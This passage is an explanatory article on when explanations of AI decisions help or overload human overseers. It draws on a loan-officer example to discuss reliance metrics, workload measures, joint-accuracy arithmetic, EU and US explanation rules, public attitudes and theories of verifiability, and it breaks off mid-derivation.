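# When Explanations of AI Decisions Help Human Oversight and When They Overload It

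## Explanations, oversight and information overload: the basic ideas

Many AI systems that help people make decisions present each output with an explanation, which is information meant to show why the system produced that output. Banks, hospitals and public agencies often run such systems under human oversight, which means that a person monitors the system and can notice its errors and correct, override or stop it. Designers add explanations partly because some laws require them and partly because they hope that overseers who can see the system's reasons will catch more of its mistakes. But explanations take time and attention to read, and many overseers are short of both.

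Suppose a loan officer reviews applications that an AI system has already scored. For one application, the screen shows "reject" and two reasons: the applicant's debt payments are 48% of income, and the credit file contains two missed payments. The officer can check both against the documents in a minute, and may notice that the missed payments belong to another person with a similar name. If the screen instead listed twenty reasons, from the debt ratio down to the number of months at the current address, each with a weight to two decimal places, the missed payments might appear ninth. The officer would then have more information about why the system rejected the application, but might well be less likely to notice the mix-up.

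### Forms of explanation

Both of the officer's lists are feature attributions, which show how much each input counted towards the output. Designers can choose among several other forms. With invented entries for the same applicant, the main ones look like this:

| Form | What it shows | For the rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input counted towards the output | Debt ratio 0.41, missed payments 0.22 |
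| Examples | Past cases that resemble this one | Four earlier applicants with similar files, three of whom defaulted |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change in the input for the output to change | With debt payments below 40% of income: "approve" |
| Rule | A condition that leads to the output | Debt ratio above 45% and a missed payment within a year: "reject" |
| Written rationale | An argument for the output in ordinary sentences | A paragraph on why this applicant may struggle to repay |
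| Trace | The record of the system's reasoning steps or actions | Opened credit file, calculated debt ratio, looked up employer |

Interfaces display feature attributions differently for text and images than for rows of numbers. For text, they can highlight the words that most influenced the AI's decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) did this with hotel reviews that an AI had classed as genuine or fake, marking the direction and strength of each word's influence. For images, interfaces usually lay a heatmap over the picture.

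Written rationales have become much more common since large language models made them easy to produce. They are also easy to read, which can be a problem. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a fluent argument for a wrong answer can hide the error. Many experiments also test predicted probabilities, such as "reject, 83%". These show the overseer how sure the system is but not why, so they are an alternative to explanations rather than a form of them.

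Every entry in the table is a local explanation because it concerns a single application. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, for example by ranking the inputs that matter most across all applicants. The officer could study a global explanation once, during training, but has new local explanations to read with each case.

### What oversight requires of a person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

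The first is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not provide this, and neither does an override that the rest of the organisation ignores. The second is epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone whose monitoring job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders lacks it. The fourth is fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has plenty of power and knowledge, but the oversight is still ineffective.

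They hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So a bank cannot fairly blame its loan officers for the system's errors if it leaves them without enough knowledge of what the system is doing.

Sterz and colleagues classify explanations as a means of epistemic access, along with transparent algorithms, log files and what-if analyses, in which the overseer changes an input to see how the output changes. Training, subject expertise and a filter that selects cases for review also improve epistemic access. Explanations should therefore be weighed against these alternatives, some of which may require less reading. An explanation also cannot make up for other missing conditions of oversight. If a branch manager reverses every override, good explanations will not help the loan officer, and if the officer has only seconds to react, there is no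 time to understand them.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), who met at a seminar in Germany in 2025, break the knowledge condition down further in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divide it into monitoring and intervention. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong until the evidence justifies stepping in. This requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention then requires a feasible action and an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to take it.

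This breakdown shows where the list of twenty reasons fails. Gaube and colleagues include explanations among the sources that make information available, along with system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts. The missed payments are available, since they are on the screen, but they are hard to detect because they are ninth in a list of mostly unimportant items. Gaube and colleagues recommend alerts and prioritisation at the detection stage to manage information overload, and they warn that explainability does not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

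### Following advice, rightly and wrongly

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, and appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. All three describe behaviour, while trust is an attitude that may not match it. For example, Schemmer and colleagues note that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the adviser's suggestion is the best option available.

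Measuring reliance is harder than defining it. If the loan officer sees the AI's "reject" before deciding and agrees, nobody can tell whether the advice changed the officer's mind or matched what the officer already thought. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They count overreliance only when a person switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and underreliance only when a person keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice. This makes the task somewhat less realistic. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real workflows include no independent first decision, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it.

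*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Both measure how much people rely on a system, but not whether they were right to. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the amount of reliance from people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

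In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and those studies used differing conceptions of it. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, reserve the term for cases of complementary performance, in which person and AI together do better than either does alone. This is a far stricter test than whether a person follows correct advice on a given case. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices as participants, so their results may not apply to professional overseers.

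### Load, overload and how to measure them

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task and its presentation demand of working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Information overload occurs when added information makes a person's decisions worse because it exceeds what the person can process in the time available. *Factors Predicting Information Overload During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Digital Age* also ties overload to the amount of information that arrives within a given period. Twenty reasons may be manageable for an officer who has half an hour per application but far too many for one who has ninety seconds.

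*The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload* explains that research on management reports often describes the relationship between the amount of information and the quality of decisions as an upside-down U, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. To demonstrate overload in this sense, an experimenter has to vary the amount of information and score the decisions. Many studies measure load instead, which is easier.

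The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration), and a weighted average of the ratings gives the workload score. Researchers often use only some of the scales. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), a study of people reading news articles with notices about AI use, kept only mental demand, effort and frustration because the readers were under no time pressure. A study of busy overseers would need to include time pressure.

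The same study used an eye tracker to record pupil diameter as a sign of mental effort. It also recorded the total time the eyes rested on the page and the number of jumps between resting points, to show how readers spread their attention. These measures do not rely on people judging their own state, but they still need interpretation, since a long look at item nine could mean careful checking or confusion.

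Response time is the easiest measure to collect, and it matters in itself wherever cases queue up, but it is not a substitute for measuring decision quality. In the experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people slower and their response times more variable, while their average accuracy stayed about the same.

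How overloaded people feel may not match how well they decide. An officer who checks each reason against the file may finish tired and annoyed but catch the error, while another may stop reading after the first line, feel fine and miss it. One participant interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reported that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence. Matthews and colleagues (2019) also question workload questionnaires themselves, because the ratings may reflect how people see themselves and be only loosely connected to how they process the task. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theoretical and methodological issues of measuring mental workload.

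Confidence is not a reliable guide either, because explanations can raise it without improving accuracy. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The explanation raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy was essentially unchanged (49.8% before and 48.8% after). Some surveys rely on self-assessment for both overload and decision quality. For example, *GenAI literacy and perceived decision quality in e-commerce* relates shoppers' sense of overload to their own opinion of how well they chose. This is useful for a shop to know, but assessing oversight requires checking whether people's answers are correct.

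### Joint accuracy and caught errors

Even the share of correct answers can mislead. Three quantities determine it. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that the overseer follows, and r the error recovery, which is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the overseer still reaches the right answer. Then

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

The first term covers cases where the AI was right and the overseer followed it, and the second covers cases where the AI was wrong and the overseer corrected it. Schoeffer and colleagues state the same identity in terms of correct adherence and correct overrides.

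Suppose the loan officer handles 1,000 applications with a system that is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, the officer follows 90% of the right advice and recovers from 30% of the errors. With explanations, the figures are 95% and 15%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 800) | 720 | 760 |
| AI errors corrected (of 200) | 60 | 30 |
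| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 780 | 790 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The explanations halved the officer's overrides but did not make the officer any better at telling good advice from bad. The officer corrected wrong advice three times as often as he or she rejected right advice, both before the change (30% against 10%) and after it (15% against 5%). Accuracy goes up because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so the officer makes 40 fewer needless overrides and only 30 fewer useful ones. A bank that looked only at the last row would conclude that the explanations work, although the officer now catches half as many errors. If an uncorrected AI error does more than a third more harm than a needless override, the bank is worse off. The system alone would have made 800 correct decisions, more than the officer achieves with it in either column.

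Schoeffer and colleagues show how general the problem is. Suppose an AI gives advice on yes-or-no decisions and is right with probability p. A person who cannot distinguish right advice from wrong, and who follows a share A of all advice, can expect an accuracy of A·p + (1 − A)·(1 − p). If p is 0.80 and this person goes from following half of the advice to following 90% of it, their accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.74, even though their judgement has not improved. An explanation that only persuades people to follow more advice will therefore look helpful whenever the AI is right more often than not.

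The identity can also show a real improvement. Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw only the AI's answer followed 62.5% of its right advice, corrected 27.5% of its errors and scored 48.5%. Those who also saw a written rationale from a language model followed 89.2% of the right advice, corrected 47.5% of the errors and scored 72.5% (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475). About 16 of the 24 points gained came from following right advice more often and about 8 from correcting more errors. Each group had only 20 people, and those who saw the rationale still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

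## What laws require and what people ask for

The loan officer and the applicant may both want to know why the system rejected an application, and the applicant may be the first to spot that the missed payments belong to somebody else. Most of the law on explanations, and much of the philosophy, concerns what decision-makers owe to people like the applicant, though some newer rules deal with overseers directly. The two groups need different things, and an explanation that satisfies one may be of little use to the other.

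### The dispute over when to explain

People cannot easily contest a decision if they do not know the reasons for it. In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh derives this right from people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put their interests to decision-makers and adapt their behaviour to the decision-makers' rules. A rejected loan applicant who gets an explanation can tell the bank that the missed payments counted against them are not theirs, or can pay off some debt before applying again.

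Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that access to the data is not enough. An applicant may accept every fact in the file and still object to what the bank inferred from it. Buijsman also summarises an argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar that organisations gain power over people when they use AI to make decisions about them, and so owe those people an account of how they use that power, even if the decisions are good.

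The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that, at least in medicine, a well-tested system can deserve trust without an explanation. People who demand explanations assume that experts can justify their advice from causal knowledge, as an engineer can explain why a bridge will hold. London argues that doctors often cannot. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

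London wants developers to test each system on varied data and against standard care before anyone trusts it. Regulators would then limit the system to specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It was right, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. The developers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London instead argues that hospitals should use the system only to predict who will die under current treatment, because the data could not show who would die without it. That seems right, but someone has to notice the difference between those two predictions, and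 a readable model is one way to do so.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that London's charge of lethal prejudice could apply to a preference for accurate but opaque systems, because patients benefit from a system only through what doctors do with its output. Buijsman makes the same point about high-stakes decisions in general and cites a study in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of an AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, because they put in less effort. This weakens the inference that a more accurate system will lead to better outcomes. It does not show that explanations would have kept the recruiters alert, and Buijsman concedes that common types of explanation have done little to improve performance in experiments.

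Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the demand for explainable AI on other grounds. He argues that whether an explanation is owed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she starts to dance, and it would be odd to require children in general to be explainable. Similarly, he thinks a bank owes a reason for refusing a loan, whether a person or a machine refused it, but not for a fraud alert that locks a card until the customer confirms the purchase.

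This leaves room for opaque systems in serious settings, provided that their role is limited. Robbins gives the example of software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it detected 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and did so 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot make matters worse, since an operator who gets no alert is in the same position as one without the software. In a footnote, however, he acknowledges a colleague's worry that operators might start to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. Such overreliance would cause deaths even though the software only gives advice.

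Robbins argues that machine learning is unnecessary for decisions that do require reasons. Suppose an AI explains that it rejected a loan applicant for being short and living in the wrong neighbourhood. The loan officer can dismiss this explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But a bank that knows the acceptable considerations could write them into an ordinary program instead.

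People can use an explanation to check a decision without fully knowing how to make that decision themselves. A loan officer can know that debt matters and height does not without knowing how much weight to give debt, income and payment history together, which machine learning estimates from past cases. Explanations can also expose errors of fact. If the reason given is specific enough to check, the officer can discover that the file contains another person's missed payments without having a complete theory of lending.

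Robbins and Buijsman hold similar views on what needs explaining. Buijsman would accept an opaque system if its user can explain the final decision without referring to the system's inner workings. He would avoid the arrangement many organisations use for oversight, in which AI makes most of the decision and people check its outputs. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, are more sceptical of legislation. They argue that explainability should meet certain conditions before it becomes a moral or legal requirement, and that current methods often fail to meet them.

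### European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires explanations and restricts their form. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a bank relies on an exception such as the customer's consent, the customer can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 12 requires organisations to give in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

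The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a dispute that tested how these articles apply together. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that she was entitled to more information. The Vienna court responsible for enforcing this finding appointed an expert, who proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted it to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the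 calculation.

In February 2025 the EU court ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

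Companies also cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. Under the ruling, they must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This way, the customer receives a short account that she can use to contest the decision, and an authority with more time and expertise can examine the details.

Article 22 leaves a gap when a person takes part in the decision. The same court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But if the lender's loan officers weigh each case themselves, Article 22 may not apply.

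The EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information", which leaves providers to work out how to be both concise and complete. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. An explanation that made overseers more likely to accept the system's errors would therefore work against Article 14 even if it satisfied Article 13.

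Article 86 lets someone seriously harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system ask the deploying organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision, though not all of them. This right covers decisions that a loan officer makes with the system's help, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Organisations do not yet have to comply with all of this. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the part of the Act containing Articles 13 and 14 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as credit and hiring. The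 date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, is 2 August 2028.

Article 86 is in a different part of the Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so Article 86 appears to have applied since then. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so it is unclear how far a rejected applicant can rely on Article 86 before that date.

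### American rules

The United States began requiring lenders to give reasons much earlier. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the official commentary, more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". By that standard, the twenty reasons in the earlier example are probably too many to be useful.

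When a lender uses a scoring system, even a short explanation must include every principal reason, however awkward, and each reason must be a factor that the system actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The regulation therefore requires accuracy even when it makes the explanation less convincing.

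Choosing four reasons from twenty also involves a judgement. The commentary accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In either case it reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. With invented figures, the two methods can rank the same two factors differently:

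| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, a rejected applicant is 15 points short on debt and 8 on credit history, so debt ranks first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 10 and 18, so credit history ranks first. Both rankings are true, but they may lead the applicant to take different steps before applying again.

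Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, clinical decision support software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, doctors must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language what the software is for, how it reaches its recommendations, and the data and testing behind it. Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption if the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, however good the explanation.

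Software that fails this condition can become subject to the FDA's rules for medical devices, under which the manufacturer may have to show that it is safe and effective. The FDA thus draws on both sides of the philosophical dispute. It relies partly on doctors' review when they can check the advice, and more on testing, as London would want, when they cannot.

### Fitting the explanation to the case

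Regulation B and the FDA guidance each deal with one type of decision. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, wrote general guidance in 2020 for organisations that explain AI decisions to the people affected. They asked organisations to consider five factors:

| Factor | What to consider | How it can change the explanation |
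|---|---|---|
| Domain | The sector and setting | People expect fuller reasons in criminal justice than from an online shop |
| Impact | How seriously the decision affects the person or society | Serious effects call for more on fairness, safety and performance |
| Data | What kind of data the system uses | Data on behaviour raises the question of what the person could change; a medical scan usually does not |
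| Urgency | How soon the person must respond | With little time, consequences and safety come first |
| Audience | What the person knows and whether he or she is vulnerable | An expert can use technical detail that would confuse others |

The guidance recommends giving explanations in layers, with the most relevant information first and the rest available to anyone who wants it. This helps with overload if the organisation chooses the first layer well. In the example of the twenty reasons, the missed payments would need to appear at the top. The guidance was never legally binding, and the ICO marked it as under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's rules on automated decisions.

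### What people say they want

The ICO and the Turing Institute drew partly on two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester in 2019. A citizens' jury brings together members of the public for several days to hear experts and discuss a policy question. Each jury had 18 members and considered AI systems that diagnosed strokes, matched donated kidneys to patients, shortlisted job applicants, and selected offenders for a rehabilitation programme. For each use, they weighed more accurate systems that explained little or nothing against less accurate ones that explained more.

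Jurors put accuracy first in the two medical cases, but in the other two they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the consequences of a wrong decision, while those who favoured explanation said that rejected job applicants could learn from it and that people could use it to find and correct bias. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) also reports the split between medical and other uses in its summary of the juries.

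Nussberger and colleagues (2022) tested whether the stakes explain this kind of pattern. In seven studies with 2,475 people, most participants liked AI systems to be interpretable, and considered this more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, those same conditions made them favour accuracy. If a survey covers only whether explanations matter, support for them will therefore be strongest in the cases where people are most willing to trade them for accuracy.

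The two sets of findings are not fully consistent. The jurors did not put accuracy first for rehabilitation programmes, even though such a programme can change the course of an offender's life. Perhaps people are less willing to accept that a prediction about behaviour has a single right answer, or to give much weight to its measured accuracy. The jurors also had days to hear evidence and argue, while survey participants usually answer alone and quickly.

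Woodruff and colleagues held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. Some of the choices involved a right to appeal or human oversight, as well as accuracy and explanation. Participants tended to see AI as good at mechanical tasks but bound by rigid criteria, and they valued what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. For an applicant with an unusual income, this might mean a loan officer who can make an exception, which an explanation of the rule cannot replace.

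*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) reviews 58 studies and sorts what users need from explanations into four groups. Users want a suitable format, complete information, some indication of how accurate the explanation is, and up-to-date information. Complete explanations could easily overload users, but the review also describes systems that show a basic explanation automatically and let users request more.

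*Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2023), by the same three researchers, reports similar wishes from focus groups in which thirty people discussed recommendations for products, housing and films. The participants wanted non-technical explanations tailored to them, with more information on demand. They also wanted to know how the system used their personal data and whether they could rely on the explanation itself. They were aged 19 to 35 and most were students, and a poor film recommendation does little harm. Their wish to control the amount of detail may be widespread, but these focus groups cannot show whether an overseer with a queue of loan applications shares it.

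None of this research measured whether explanations helped anyone catch an error. The people in the juries and workshops were told how accurate each system was, and Woodruff and colleagues exaggerated some of the trade-offs to prompt discussion. Several of the works that Buijsman cites find no clear conflict between accuracy and explainability in practice. When a person oversees a system, the accuracy of the final decisions also depends on how often that person follows correct advice and recovers from errors. For example, an opaque system might be right 95% of the time, with an overseer who follows 90% of its correct advice and recovers from 10% of its errors. Their joint accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A system that explains itself might be right only 85% of the time, but if its overseer follows 95% of its correct advice and recovers from half of its errors, joint accuracy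 is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50, or about 0.88. If the explanations leave error recovery at 10%, joint accuracy falls to about 0.82. A juror choosing between the two systems cannot know which of these outcomes to expect.

Requests for control over explanations have a similar limit. Clinicians' requests are also preferences, and people who review an AI's reasoning traces may prefer a display that isn't the most helpful one. Even overseers who can open a fuller explanation at any time must first suspect a problem, and a persuasive first line may remove that suspicion just when the AI has made a mistake.

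## Theories of why explanations help or overwhelm

### Weighing the cost of checking

The loan officer can handle an application in three ways: accept the system's score, work through the file alone, or use the explanation to check the score. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose among these strategies by weighing the effort each takes against the benefit of a right answer, often without noticing. On this view, overreliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. For instance, people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking more worthwhile than working alone or trusting blindly.

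Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. The burden of a strategy is the effort it takes plus the chance of a mistake times the harm of a mistake. Suppose the officer considers a wrong decision as bad as 30 minutes of extra work, and the system is wrong on 20% of applications. Accepting every score takes no effort, but mistakes add a burden of 0.20 × 30 = 6 minutes per application. Working alone takes 12 minutes and leaves a 10% error rate, for a total of 15 minutes. Checking two listed reasons takes 2 minutes and leaves a 5% error rate, for a total of 3.5 minutes.

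| Case | Accept the score | Work alone | Check the explanation | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reasons | 6 | 15 | 3.5 | Check |
| Twenty reasons, which take 8 minutes to check | 6 | 15 | 9.5 | Accept |
| Twenty reasons, mistakes twice as harmful | 12 | 18 | 11 | Check |
| Two reasons, easy file (2 minutes alone, 5% errors) | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Check or work alone |

With a harm of 30, checking is better than accepting blindly only if it takes less than (0.20 − 0.05) × 30 = 4.5 minutes. Checking twenty reasons takes longer than that, so the officer stops checking even though the list contains the two facts that matter. Doubling the harm raises the limit to 9 minutes. The officer would have done the work for the easy file anyway, so adding an explanation does not change overreliance.

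The same arithmetic suggests that people will check a system less when it is more accurate. If the system errs on 4% of applications and checking still catches three quarters of its errors, the limit falls to 0.04 × 0.75 × 30 = 0.9 minutes. That would fit the behavior of the recruiters who put in less effort when their AI was more accurate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore predict that explanations will reduce overreliance more when tasks are harder, when explanations are easier to understand, and when accuracy pays better. Their experiments with mazes mostly supported this, but explanations made no difference in mazes of medium difficulty, where they had expected a benefit. The model's main weakness is that almost any result will fit it unless researchers measure effort separately, because one can always reply that the explanation did not save enough effort. They themselves suggest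 that explanations failed in earlier experiments because one task was too easy and the explanations for another were too complicated. In one study, however, they did measure effort separately, by finding out how much pay people would give up to have an explanation.

The model also leaves out trust, which could reverse its predictions. Suppose the officer believes, merely because an explanation is present, that the system errs on 5% of applications instead of 20%. The officer then expects to lose 1.5 minutes by accepting without checking, less than the 2 minutes a check takes, so the explanation leads the officer to stop checking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspect that something like this is common. They argue that people rarely analyse each explanation, and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is and treat explanations as a sign of competence.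 If so, the officer does not compare checking with accepting for each application, and a clearer explanation will do little good unless something prompts the officer to think about it.

### Whether people can check the answer

An explanation that takes little effort to read is of little use if it does not bear on whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2022), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They consider this more important than faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the AI reached its answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model is faithful, but nobody can use it to check a decision. An argument the AI constructs afterwards may let a person confirm the answer even if it is unfaithful.

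The same explanation format can help in one task and fail in another. If an AI answers a factual question and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that contains the answer, the reader can quickly confirm it. But if it classifies a review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced the classification, the reader still has to judge the review. Fok and Weld compare the useful cases to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but quick to check. Finding a path through a maze, for example, takes much longer than checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall.

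They illustrate perfect verification with two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, while their AI is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell from the AI's explanations whether it is right, so they accept its correct answers and solve the other cases themselves. In the joint accuracy formula, a is 1 and r is the person's own accuracy, so Avery reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82 and Blake reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55. Both do better than they would alone, even though the AI is very poor, but Blake still gets almost half the cases wrong because knowing that the AI is wrong does not reveal the right answer.

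Most real explanations allow much less. Fok and Weld describe two ways a feature attribution can mislead a person who uses it to check a decision. The AI may make a bad decision for a plausible reason, so nothing looks wrong. It may also make a good decision for a bad reason, so the person rejects a correct answer. The loan officer faces the second risk after finding that the missed payments belong to someone else. The system used false information, but the applicant's debt may still be a good reason to refuse the loan. The officer has to reassess the application, so the explanation has saved no time.

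Some answers are also impossible to verify when the decision is made. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays. Under the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when people follow whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. Experiments rarely score reliance this way, so some of the overreliance they report on tasks such as predicting crime or default may be bad luck.

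People sometimes need a longer explanation to verify an AI's answer. Suppose an AI names the exit with the shortest route in a maze with three exits and draws the path to it. The person can see that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect this explanation to fail, and expect one that draws the shortest paths to all three exits to succeed. The added paths would let the person check that the AI chose the shortest route.

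As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 pairings of a study with a task. In five of them, explanations clearly led to complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone: trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two kinds of multiple-choice test in which people could interact with the AI. In three others, people and AI together also beat either alone, but they did so with or without explanations. However, Fok and Weld built the theory to explain existing results, and they treat verifiability as a matter of degree. The theory could become circular if researchers decide how verifiable an explanation is only after seeing whether it helped. A fair test would have to rate explanations in advance, for example by timing how long people take to confirm or reject an answer with each one.

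### The limit on what an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the facts of a case relate to the outcome and always chooses the best action. Let s be the true state (the applicant will repay or default), a the action, and u(a, s) the payoff. The best average payoff that anyone can achieve with information V is

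R(V) = E[ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V ] ].

The inner expectation is the average payoff of an action given what V reveals, and the outer one averages over all the cases that might come up. Now let X be the facts of the case, Ŷ the AI's output and Z an explanation that the system computes from X and Ŷ. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

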